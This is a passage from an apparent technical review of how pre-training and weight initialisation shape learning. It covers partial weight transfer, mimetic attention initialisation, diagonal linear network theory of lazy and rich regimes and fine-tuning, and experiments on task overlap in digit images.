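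The strongest evidence for reused operations comes from transferring only part of the network. After pre-training on copying, a model that kept all its weights reached 18.8% on lookup. When Shinnick and colleagues kept only the attention weights and reset the rest to random values, it reached 99.0%. Copying and lookup both require the model to find the right earlier symbol, and attention does this. The remaining weights had apparently become too specialised for copying.

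They also combined attention weights from a model pre-trained on Set with MLP weights from one pre-trained on a cellular automaton. The combined model averaged 89.3% across lookup, the two kinds of addition, and sorting, compared with 57.4% for a model that started from random weights. Pre-training evidently gave each part something useful that worked without the rest of its original network.

### How far the two studies disagree

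Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of target tasks. Lookup depends on one precise operation, which shuffling destroys. Wu and colleagues mostly used tasks involving real text, on which a model can improve in many ways. The results for text alone are much closer when measured against the benefit of the synthetic task itself. Wu and colleagues recovered 39% of the normal benefit with the statistics of Set and 65% with its exact weights, so the statistics kept about 60% of what Set provided. This is close to the 64% on the stories, though the 64% is very rough.

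A weak random baseline partly explains why scale mattered so much in T5, where changing one layer-norm value brought a big improvement. But a weak baseline cannot be the whole explanation, because random weights also did very badly on lookup, and giving them the right scale hardly helped there. Correcting the scale helps only if a poor scale was limiting the network.

The architectures differ too. T5-Small has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, whereas the models in the shuffling tests had two layers, so errors of scale had fewer layers in which to build up. The choice of model can even reverse the effect of a source task. Pre-training on copying recovered 46% of the normal benefit in T5 but lowered accuracy on the stories from 40.2% to 37.9%.

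The controls also differ slightly. Wu and colleagues matched each tensor separately. If shuffling within a layer mixed weights from different tensors, it also removed the differences in scale between them. When they matched only one standard deviation per layer, Wu and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well in most cases, but with the copying model's statistics, the gain on summarisation almost disappeared.

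These differences explain much of the disagreement, but not how much scale contributed to the data savings for text, code and mathematics. The shuffling tests used models thousands of times smaller than those that produced the savings.

### Reversed sequences and molecules

In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach in chemistry, where labelled data are scarce. They trained a transformer first on synthetic sequences, then on 250,000 molecules written as strings of characters, and finally on predicting a measured property. The best synthetic task, recovering hidden symbols in a reversed copy of a sequence, reduced the error in predicting lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats) by 4.8%. A published version of the model trained on about 100 million molecules reduced it by 5.4%.

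The 4.8% figure may be somewhat optimistic, since it is the best result from five source tasks and averages only three fine-tuning runs. A dataset of 642 molecules showed no clear benefit. The published model also did worse than the baseline on that dataset, so it is probably too small to show such differences.

Longer synthetic pre-training sometimes made results worse. In one series of experiments without the molecular stage, Friedemann and colleagues pre-trained a model on matching brackets. After 6,000 steps, its error in predicting lipophilicity was 9.6% lower than when starting from random weights, but after 24,000 steps it was 13.3% higher. By then the model had solved the bracket task almost perfectly. Springer and colleagues had found that language models can also become harder to fine-tune as pre-training continues.

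Transferring only the attention weights largely prevented this decline for bracket tasks, which suggests that the other weights had become too specialised. Shuffling the symbols in the synthetic sequences removed the benefit for all five source tasks. Friedemann and colleagues did not shuffle the weights themselves, so their experiments do not measure how much the scale of the weights contributed.

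### Attention weights written by hand

If pre-training leaves a simple pattern in the weights, a researcher can write that pattern in directly. Trockman and Kolter did this for vision transformers and called it mimetic initialisation. Their formula sets the products of two pairs of weight matrices in each attention layer:

W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7 Z + 0.7 I

W_V W_P ≈ 0.4 Z′ − 0.4 I

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and W_P projects to the layer's output. I is the identity matrix, and Z and Z′ are random noise. A singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as two rotations with a set of scalings between them, splits each product into separate weight matrices. W_Q and W_K each get one rotation and the square root of the scalings. Each attention head has room for only the largest components, so the query-key product is approximate.

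To see what the identity matrix does, write each patch's input as x + p, where x is its content and p its position embedding. If the contents are independent with mean zero, the noise averages out, and the average match score between two different patches i and j is

0.7 · pᵢ · pⱼ

This product is larger for nearby patches, whose position embeddings are similar, so the network starts with some local attention. (For a patch compared with itself, its content adds a further large term.)

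Across ten sizes of transformer, the formula raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 to 7.8 percentage points, and the gain tended to be larger in bigger networks. Trockman and Kolter also removed or changed individual parts of the formula in a network that reached 86.7% accuracy when trained from ordinary random weights.

| Starting point | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 91.4% |
| Plus sign instead of minus in W_V W_P | 89.7% |
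| Queries and keys only | 89.2% |
| Random position embeddings | 88.7% |
| Wave-shaped position embeddings only | 87.4% |
| Values and projection only | 87.2% |

These results support the initialisation account, because the network has never trained on another task and so has learned nothing it could reuse. The synthetic Gabor filters that sped up training on medical images were not learned from another task either. These text results also count against the narrowest version of that account, in which only the scale of the weights matters. Changing the minus sign to a plus lowered performance by 1.7 points, even though it left the typical size of the weights the same.

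Matching the weights' statistics could not have produced this starting point, because drawing W_Q and W_K independently with mean zero gives a product that averages zero whatever their variance. Patches therefore do not systematically attend more to their neighbours.

The pattern is less clear in language models, where the signs are often reversed, and the formula helped less with text. Trockman and Kolter (2026) extended the idea to MLP layers in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*. They trained about 10,000 tiny networks and found that MLP weights in the same row or column tended to vary together. They imitated this by adding a small constant to every weight in the first MLP layer. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of DeiT-S after 100 epochs from 68.4% to 68.8%. The gain was larger early in training, and in a small convolutional network it faded within about 50 epochs. A statistics-matched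 redraw would preserve the shifted mean, unlike the relation between queries and keys.

In 2024 and 2025, Zheng and colleagues developed another method, structured initialisation, which gives attention a spatial pattern at the start of training without changing the architecture. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) reports that the method improved results on small and medium datasets and remained competitive on large ones, but warns that training may not preserve the pattern.

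Jiang and colleagues suggest that hand-written weights might eventually replace synthetic pre-training for text too. Their reasoning is that a few lines of code can describe the synthetic data, so a formula for the starting weights might capture what a model learns from that data.

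## A solvable model in which the starting point carries the features

Hand-written attention weights blur the line between a learned feature and a good starting point. In a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to solve exactly, the two are the same thing. The network multiplies each input number by two weights in turn and adds up the results:

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + u₃v₃x₃ + …

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard form of the model, in which each hidden unit connects to only one input. Input coordinate i therefore has an effective weight βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, the product of the weights into and out of its hidden unit. The network can compute only the functions that ordinary linear regression can, but it learns differently because training adjusts uᵢ and vᵢ rather than βᵢ directly. Each coordinate represents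 a feature, and a network has learned the feature if the coordinate's weights are large.

### How fast each coordinate learns

Let gᵢ be the amount by which the loss falls per unit increase in βᵢ. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the chain rule gives

rate of change of uᵢ = vᵢ · gᵢ

rate of change of vᵢ = uᵢ · gᵢ

Since βᵢ is the product of the two weights, the product rule gives

rate of change of βᵢ = vᵢ · (vᵢgᵢ) + uᵢ · (uᵢgᵢ) = (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) · gᵢ

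The gradient sets the direction in which βᵢ moves, and uᵢ² + vᵢ² sets how fast. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for a slightly larger version of the network.

Suppose pre-training has left one coordinate at u = v = 1 and another at u = v = 0.1. Their speeds are 1² + 1² = 2 and 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so for the same gradient the first coordinate's effective weight initially changes 100 times as fast. The second speeds up as its weights grow. Under a constant gradient, its effective weight grows exponentially and takes about 2.3 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 1, while the first coordinate's takes about 0.35 units to double from 1 to 2.

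We can describe the same two large weights by saying that the network reuses the first coordinate as a feature, or that it starts from a point where it learns quickly along that coordinate.

Redrawing weights with matched statistics preserves the overall scale of the layer, which can speed up learning in general without directing it to the right features. Suppose pre-training leaves the useful tenth of the coordinates at 1 and the rest at 0.1. After a Mean Var redraw of both layers, every coordinate has an average speed of about 0.22, which is 11 times faster than if all the weights had started at 0.1. Compared with keeping the exact pre-trained weights, the useful coordinates are nine times slower and the useless ones are 11 times faster.

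Speed also affects what the network ends up learning. Suppose there is one training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1. Any two effective weights that add up to 1 fit it perfectly. If both start at zero and their speeds stay at 2 and 0.02, they end at about 0.99 and 0.01. The pre-trained coordinate accounts for nearly all of the fit because its weight grows 100 times faster.

### Lazy and rich learning

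The speeds stayed fixed in that example, but in general they change as the weights change. How much they change depends on the starting scale of the weights. This is easiest to see if each coordinate has a second pair of weights, whose product the network subtracts from the product of the first. If the two pairs start equal, βᵢ starts at zero however large the weights are.

If all four weights start at 100, each has to move by only 0.0025 to bring βᵢ to 1. The speeds hardly change, so the network behaves like linear regression with fixed features, which is called lazy learning. If the weights start at 0.01, the pair that the network adds has to grow about a hundredfold, and the coordinate's speed increases about 5,000 times as it does. A coordinate that gets slightly ahead then pulls further ahead, and a few coordinates end up accounting for most of the network's output. This is called rich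 learning, in which training reshapes the features.

Woodworth and colleagues worked out which solution the network reaches when many solutions fit the training data. If all coordinates start equal, very large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared effective weights, which spreads the fit over many coordinates. Very small starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is usually sparse (most effective weights are zero). If only 5 of 1,000 inputs matter, the number of examples needed is proportional to 5 · ln 1,000 (about 35) for the sparse solution and to 1,000 for the spread-out one.

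Small starting weights slow training. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) describes a plateau in which the loss barely changes before the network learns the coordinates one by one. With large starting weights the loss falls quickly, but the network generalises poorly. Faster convergence from larger weights therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, and on a sparse task the result may be worse. Similarly, Chizat and colleagues found that error on new data rose with the variance of the starting weights in a small network with rectifiers.

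The balance between the layers also matters. A coordinate with u = 1 and v = 0.01 has the same effective weight as one with u = v = 0.1, but its speed is 1.0001 instead of 0.02. Azulay and colleagues showed that unequal layers push the network towards lazy learning even when the product of the weights is small. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) finds that the relative scale of the layers also matters in linear networks whose units connect to every input.

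### What fine-tuning inherits

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis to pre-training followed by fine-tuning in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. After pre-training, they sum the first-layer weights of each coordinate's two pairs and use that sum in both. They also reset every second-layer weight to a fixed value γ, much as practitioners replace the output layer. All effective weights are then zero again, so the network no longer produces its source-task outputs. Pre-training can help only through the size of the first-layer weights, which sets how fast each coordinate learns.

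If bᵢ is the effective weight that coordinate i had learned on the source, its new first-layer weight satisfies

uᵢ² = c(1 + λ) · (1 + √(1 + (bᵢ/c)²))

Here c is the overall scale of the weights before pre-training, and λ measures the relative size of the two layers, from −1 when the second is much larger to 1 when the first is much larger. The table gives uᵢ² + γ², which is proportional to the speed at the start of fine-tuning, for a coordinate that the source task used (bᵢ = 1) and one that it did not (bᵢ = 0).

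| c | λ | γ | Used coordinate | Unused coordinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1.001 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 0.001 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.00002 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 2.001 | 1.002 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 200.005 | 200 | 1 |

A large γ or a large overall scale removes the advantage of the used coordinate. A smaller first layer keeps the ratio at 500 but makes both speeds 100 times lower, which moves the network towards rich learning. This works because training with small steps never changes the difference uᵢ² − vᵢ². If the first layer starts smaller than the second, it is still smaller after pre-training, and resetting the second layer leaves only small weights.

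With very small weights, though, the head start matters less. Growth is exponential, so the time a coordinate needs depends on the logarithm of its starting size. Shrinking the first layer adds the same delay to both coordinates, so the fixed lead becomes a smaller part of the total time.

### Four regimes and the tasks that suit them

Anguita and colleagues proved that fine-tuning finds the solution that minimises a penalty among all those that fit the target data. They distinguished four regimes according to whether this penalty favours sparse solutions and whether it depends on pre-training.

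| Regime | Penalty | How to reach it | Target task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pre-training | Sum of \|βᵢ\| | First layer far smaller than the second, γ near 0 | Sparse, using coordinates that the source did not |
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | Sum of βᵢ²/\|bᵢ\| | Small overall scale, second layer far smaller than the first, γ near 0 | Uses the same coordinates as the source |
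| Lazy, independent of pre-training | Sum of βᵢ² | Large overall scale or large γ | None of the three kinds tested |
| Rich, dependent on pre-training | Between the others | Small overall scale, layers closer in size, γ near 0 | Uses a small subset of the source's coordinates |

No choice of starting weights gives both the strongest preference for sparse solutions and the strongest dependence on pre-training. The last regime is a compromise between the two. Lippl and Lindsey (2023) had already described one form of this regime in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*. They called it nested feature selection because the fine-tuned network relies on a sparse subset of its pre-trained features.

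Anguita and colleagues calculated the error on new data for artificial tasks with random inputs. A tenth of the coordinates mattered for the source task, and they varied how many of these also mattered for the target. The error is the squared distance between the true and the learned effective weights. When there are very many coordinates, the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, reduces the calculation to estimating one coordinate through noise. The noise level depends on the errors in all the other coordinates, so the noise and the errors have to be solved for together. This gives a formula for the error in terms of the starting weights, the overlap between the tasks and the number of examples. The replica method is not a rigorous proof in general, so they also trained diagonal networks directly to check the formula.

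A smaller first layer increased the error when the target used all of the source's coordinates, but reduced it when the target used only a tenth of them. These results assume that pre-training learned the source task perfectly. When there were too few source examples to do so, a smaller first layer could reduce the error even if the tasks overlapped completely, because it let the network correct what it had learned badly.

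### Tests on a ResNet and a transformer

To test the theory on real networks, Anguita and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Before pre-training, they multiplied the weights of the first layer and the first three of the four stages by a factor κ. Values of κ below 1 improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts for a target that needs only some of the pre-trained features. Scaling up the whole network reduced accuracy. Scaling down the output layer after pre-training improved accuracy for intermediate numbers of examples.

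A small κ still helped when fine-tuning used photographs of house numbers, when the classes were split 60 to 40, and, to a slightly lesser extent, when training used Adam. After fine-tuning, the activations of the last stage varied along fewer independent directions than before, and most of those directions were already present after pre-training. We would expect this if fine-tuning selects a subset of existing features.

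The accuracy results have other possible explanations. Because ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, a small κ may work partly by making each update proportionally larger. κ also applies from the start of pre-training, so it can change which features the network learns. Accuracy did not improve steadily as κ fell, though the differences between values were not statistically significant. The researchers also did not control how many features the classes shared.

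They had more control over the overlap in a test with a small transformer. They pre-trained it to add and multiply numbers modulo 33, 145 and 194, where the answer is the remainder after dividing by the modulus. They then fine-tuned it on nine moduli. Three were the same as before, three shared prime factors with them, and three had only new prime factors. For example, a number's remainder modulo 55 follows from its remainders modulo 5 and 11, which are factors of 145 and 33 respectively. The moduli with only new factors were noticeably harder, which fits the idea that the model reuses features for particular primes. Over 25 random seeds, starting with smaller weights in the embedding layer generally gave lower errors.

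### How many examples pre-training can save

Anguita and colleagues reset the network's outputs to zero before fine-tuning. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) kept the outputs and asked how many target examples pre-training saves.

Without noise in the data, the number of examples that suffices is proportional to the sum of three counts:

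- the coordinates that matter for the target
- the irrelevant coordinates that the network inherited from pre-training
- the relevant coordinates that pre-training missed or gave the wrong sign, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of coordinates

The logarithm comes from having to find the relevant coordinates among all the others, and it applies only to those that pre-training did not supply correctly. Suppose 50 of 10,000 coordinates matter. Without pre-training, the sum is 50 + 50 · ln 10,000, or about 510. If pre-training found 45 of them with the right signs and added no irrelevant ones, the sum is 50 + 5 · ln 10,000, or about 96. The actual requirement is some constant times these numbers, so only the comparison is meaningful.

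In this analysis, the inherited signs matter much more than the inherited sizes. Declèves and colleagues study the limit in which the two weights of each coordinate start almost equal in size. A coordinate near zero then barely moves for a long time, whereas an inherited one can adjust immediately, whatever its size. To change sign, an inherited coordinate has to pass through zero, where it nearly stops. In effect, fine-tuning applies no penalty to using an inherited coordinate with its old sign, the usual penalty to using a new coordinate, and twice that penalty to reversing an inherited sign.

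When the data are noisy, training has to stop early, because a network that fits the training examples perfectly also fits the noise. With a suitable stopping rule, fine-tuning finds every relevant coordinate before it adds any new irrelevant ones, but it may keep irrelevant ones from the starting point. The bound gains two terms that grow with the number of missing or wrongly signed coordinates. The researchers suspect these terms are an artefact of their proof.

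They compared fine-tuning with the weighted Lasso, a form of regression that penalises pre-trained coordinates less than the others. When pre-training supplies only relevant coordinates with the right signs, the two methods need similar numbers of examples. In that case, the starting weights contain little useful information beyond a list of coordinates and signs, which one could also give to the regression directly. The weighted Lasso ignores signs, so wrong signs don't affect it, and it removes inherited mistakes more reliably than fine-tuning does.

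These guarantees need strong assumptions. The target must be sparse, and the inputs must be independent draws from a normal distribution. The results for the noisy case also require low noise and relevant coordinates of comparable strength. The analysis takes the pre-trained weights as given, so it does not show how often real pre-training finds the right coordinates.

### Two digits in one image

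Researchers rarely know how much two real tasks overlap. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, built image tasks whose overlap they could set. Each image shows two digits side by side. They trained a network to name the left digit, then retrained only the output layer to name the right digit. They varied the correlation between the two labels from 0, when the digits are independent, to 1, when they always match.

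Accuracy on the right digit rose with the correlation. But even at zero correlation, when the right half of the image was useless for the source task, accuracy stayed above the 10% expected by chance. Mohamud and Brink attribute this to the random starting weights, which still pass on some information about the right digit because training on the left digit does not erase them.

Their control experiment complicates this explanation. In a fully connected network, they set the first-layer weights from the right half of the image to zero before training on the left digit. Accuracy on the right digit was still about 49% or 69% for handwritten digits, depending on the kind of digit on the left, and about 20% for house numbers. These results were similar to those from ordinary random weights. They suggest that training moves the zeroed weights slightly, and the retrained output layer can evidently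 use the weak signal that results.

A network can also beat chance without benefiting from pre-training. An output layer on frozen random layers would probably beat chance too, but Mohamud and Brink do not report that comparison. Similarly, in a diagonal network, coordinates that the source task does not use stay near their starting values. The network can still use them to learn the target task, but pre-training gives it no head start on them.

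In a much simpler linear model with a single hidden unit, there was no transfer when the features for the two tasks were uncorrelated. Training on the source task gave no weight to the features that only the target task needed, so the hidden unit carried no information about them.

Correlations can also make unrelated tasks look related. Mohamud and Brink trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats and then used it, without retraining, to tell camels from beds. It did well, probably because dogs and camels are more often outdoors, and cats and beds indoors. It did slightly worse than chance at telling coffee from coins until they retrained the output layer.

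### Fixed coordinates and no hierarchy

In a diagonal network, the coordinates exist before training begins. Pre-training can strengthen some of them but cannot create new ones, whereas training an image classifier turns random filters into edge detectors. Pre-training also cannot rotate the coordinates, so the model cannot reproduce the way pre-training on random labels aligns filters with image patches.

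Anguita and colleagues point out that training a network with rectifiers changes both the direction and the size of a unit's input weights. The direction determines which pattern the unit responds to, and the size changes according to the same equations as in a diagonal network. The diagonal model therefore describes how a network strengthens or weakens features it already has, but not how one feature turns into another.

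The model also has no hierarchy, because no coordinate builds on another. It cannot explain why edge detectors in the lower layers transfer better than the object detectors above them, or why separating layers that trained together lowers accuracy. Because it has only two layers of weights, it also does not capture how errors in scale compound with depth.
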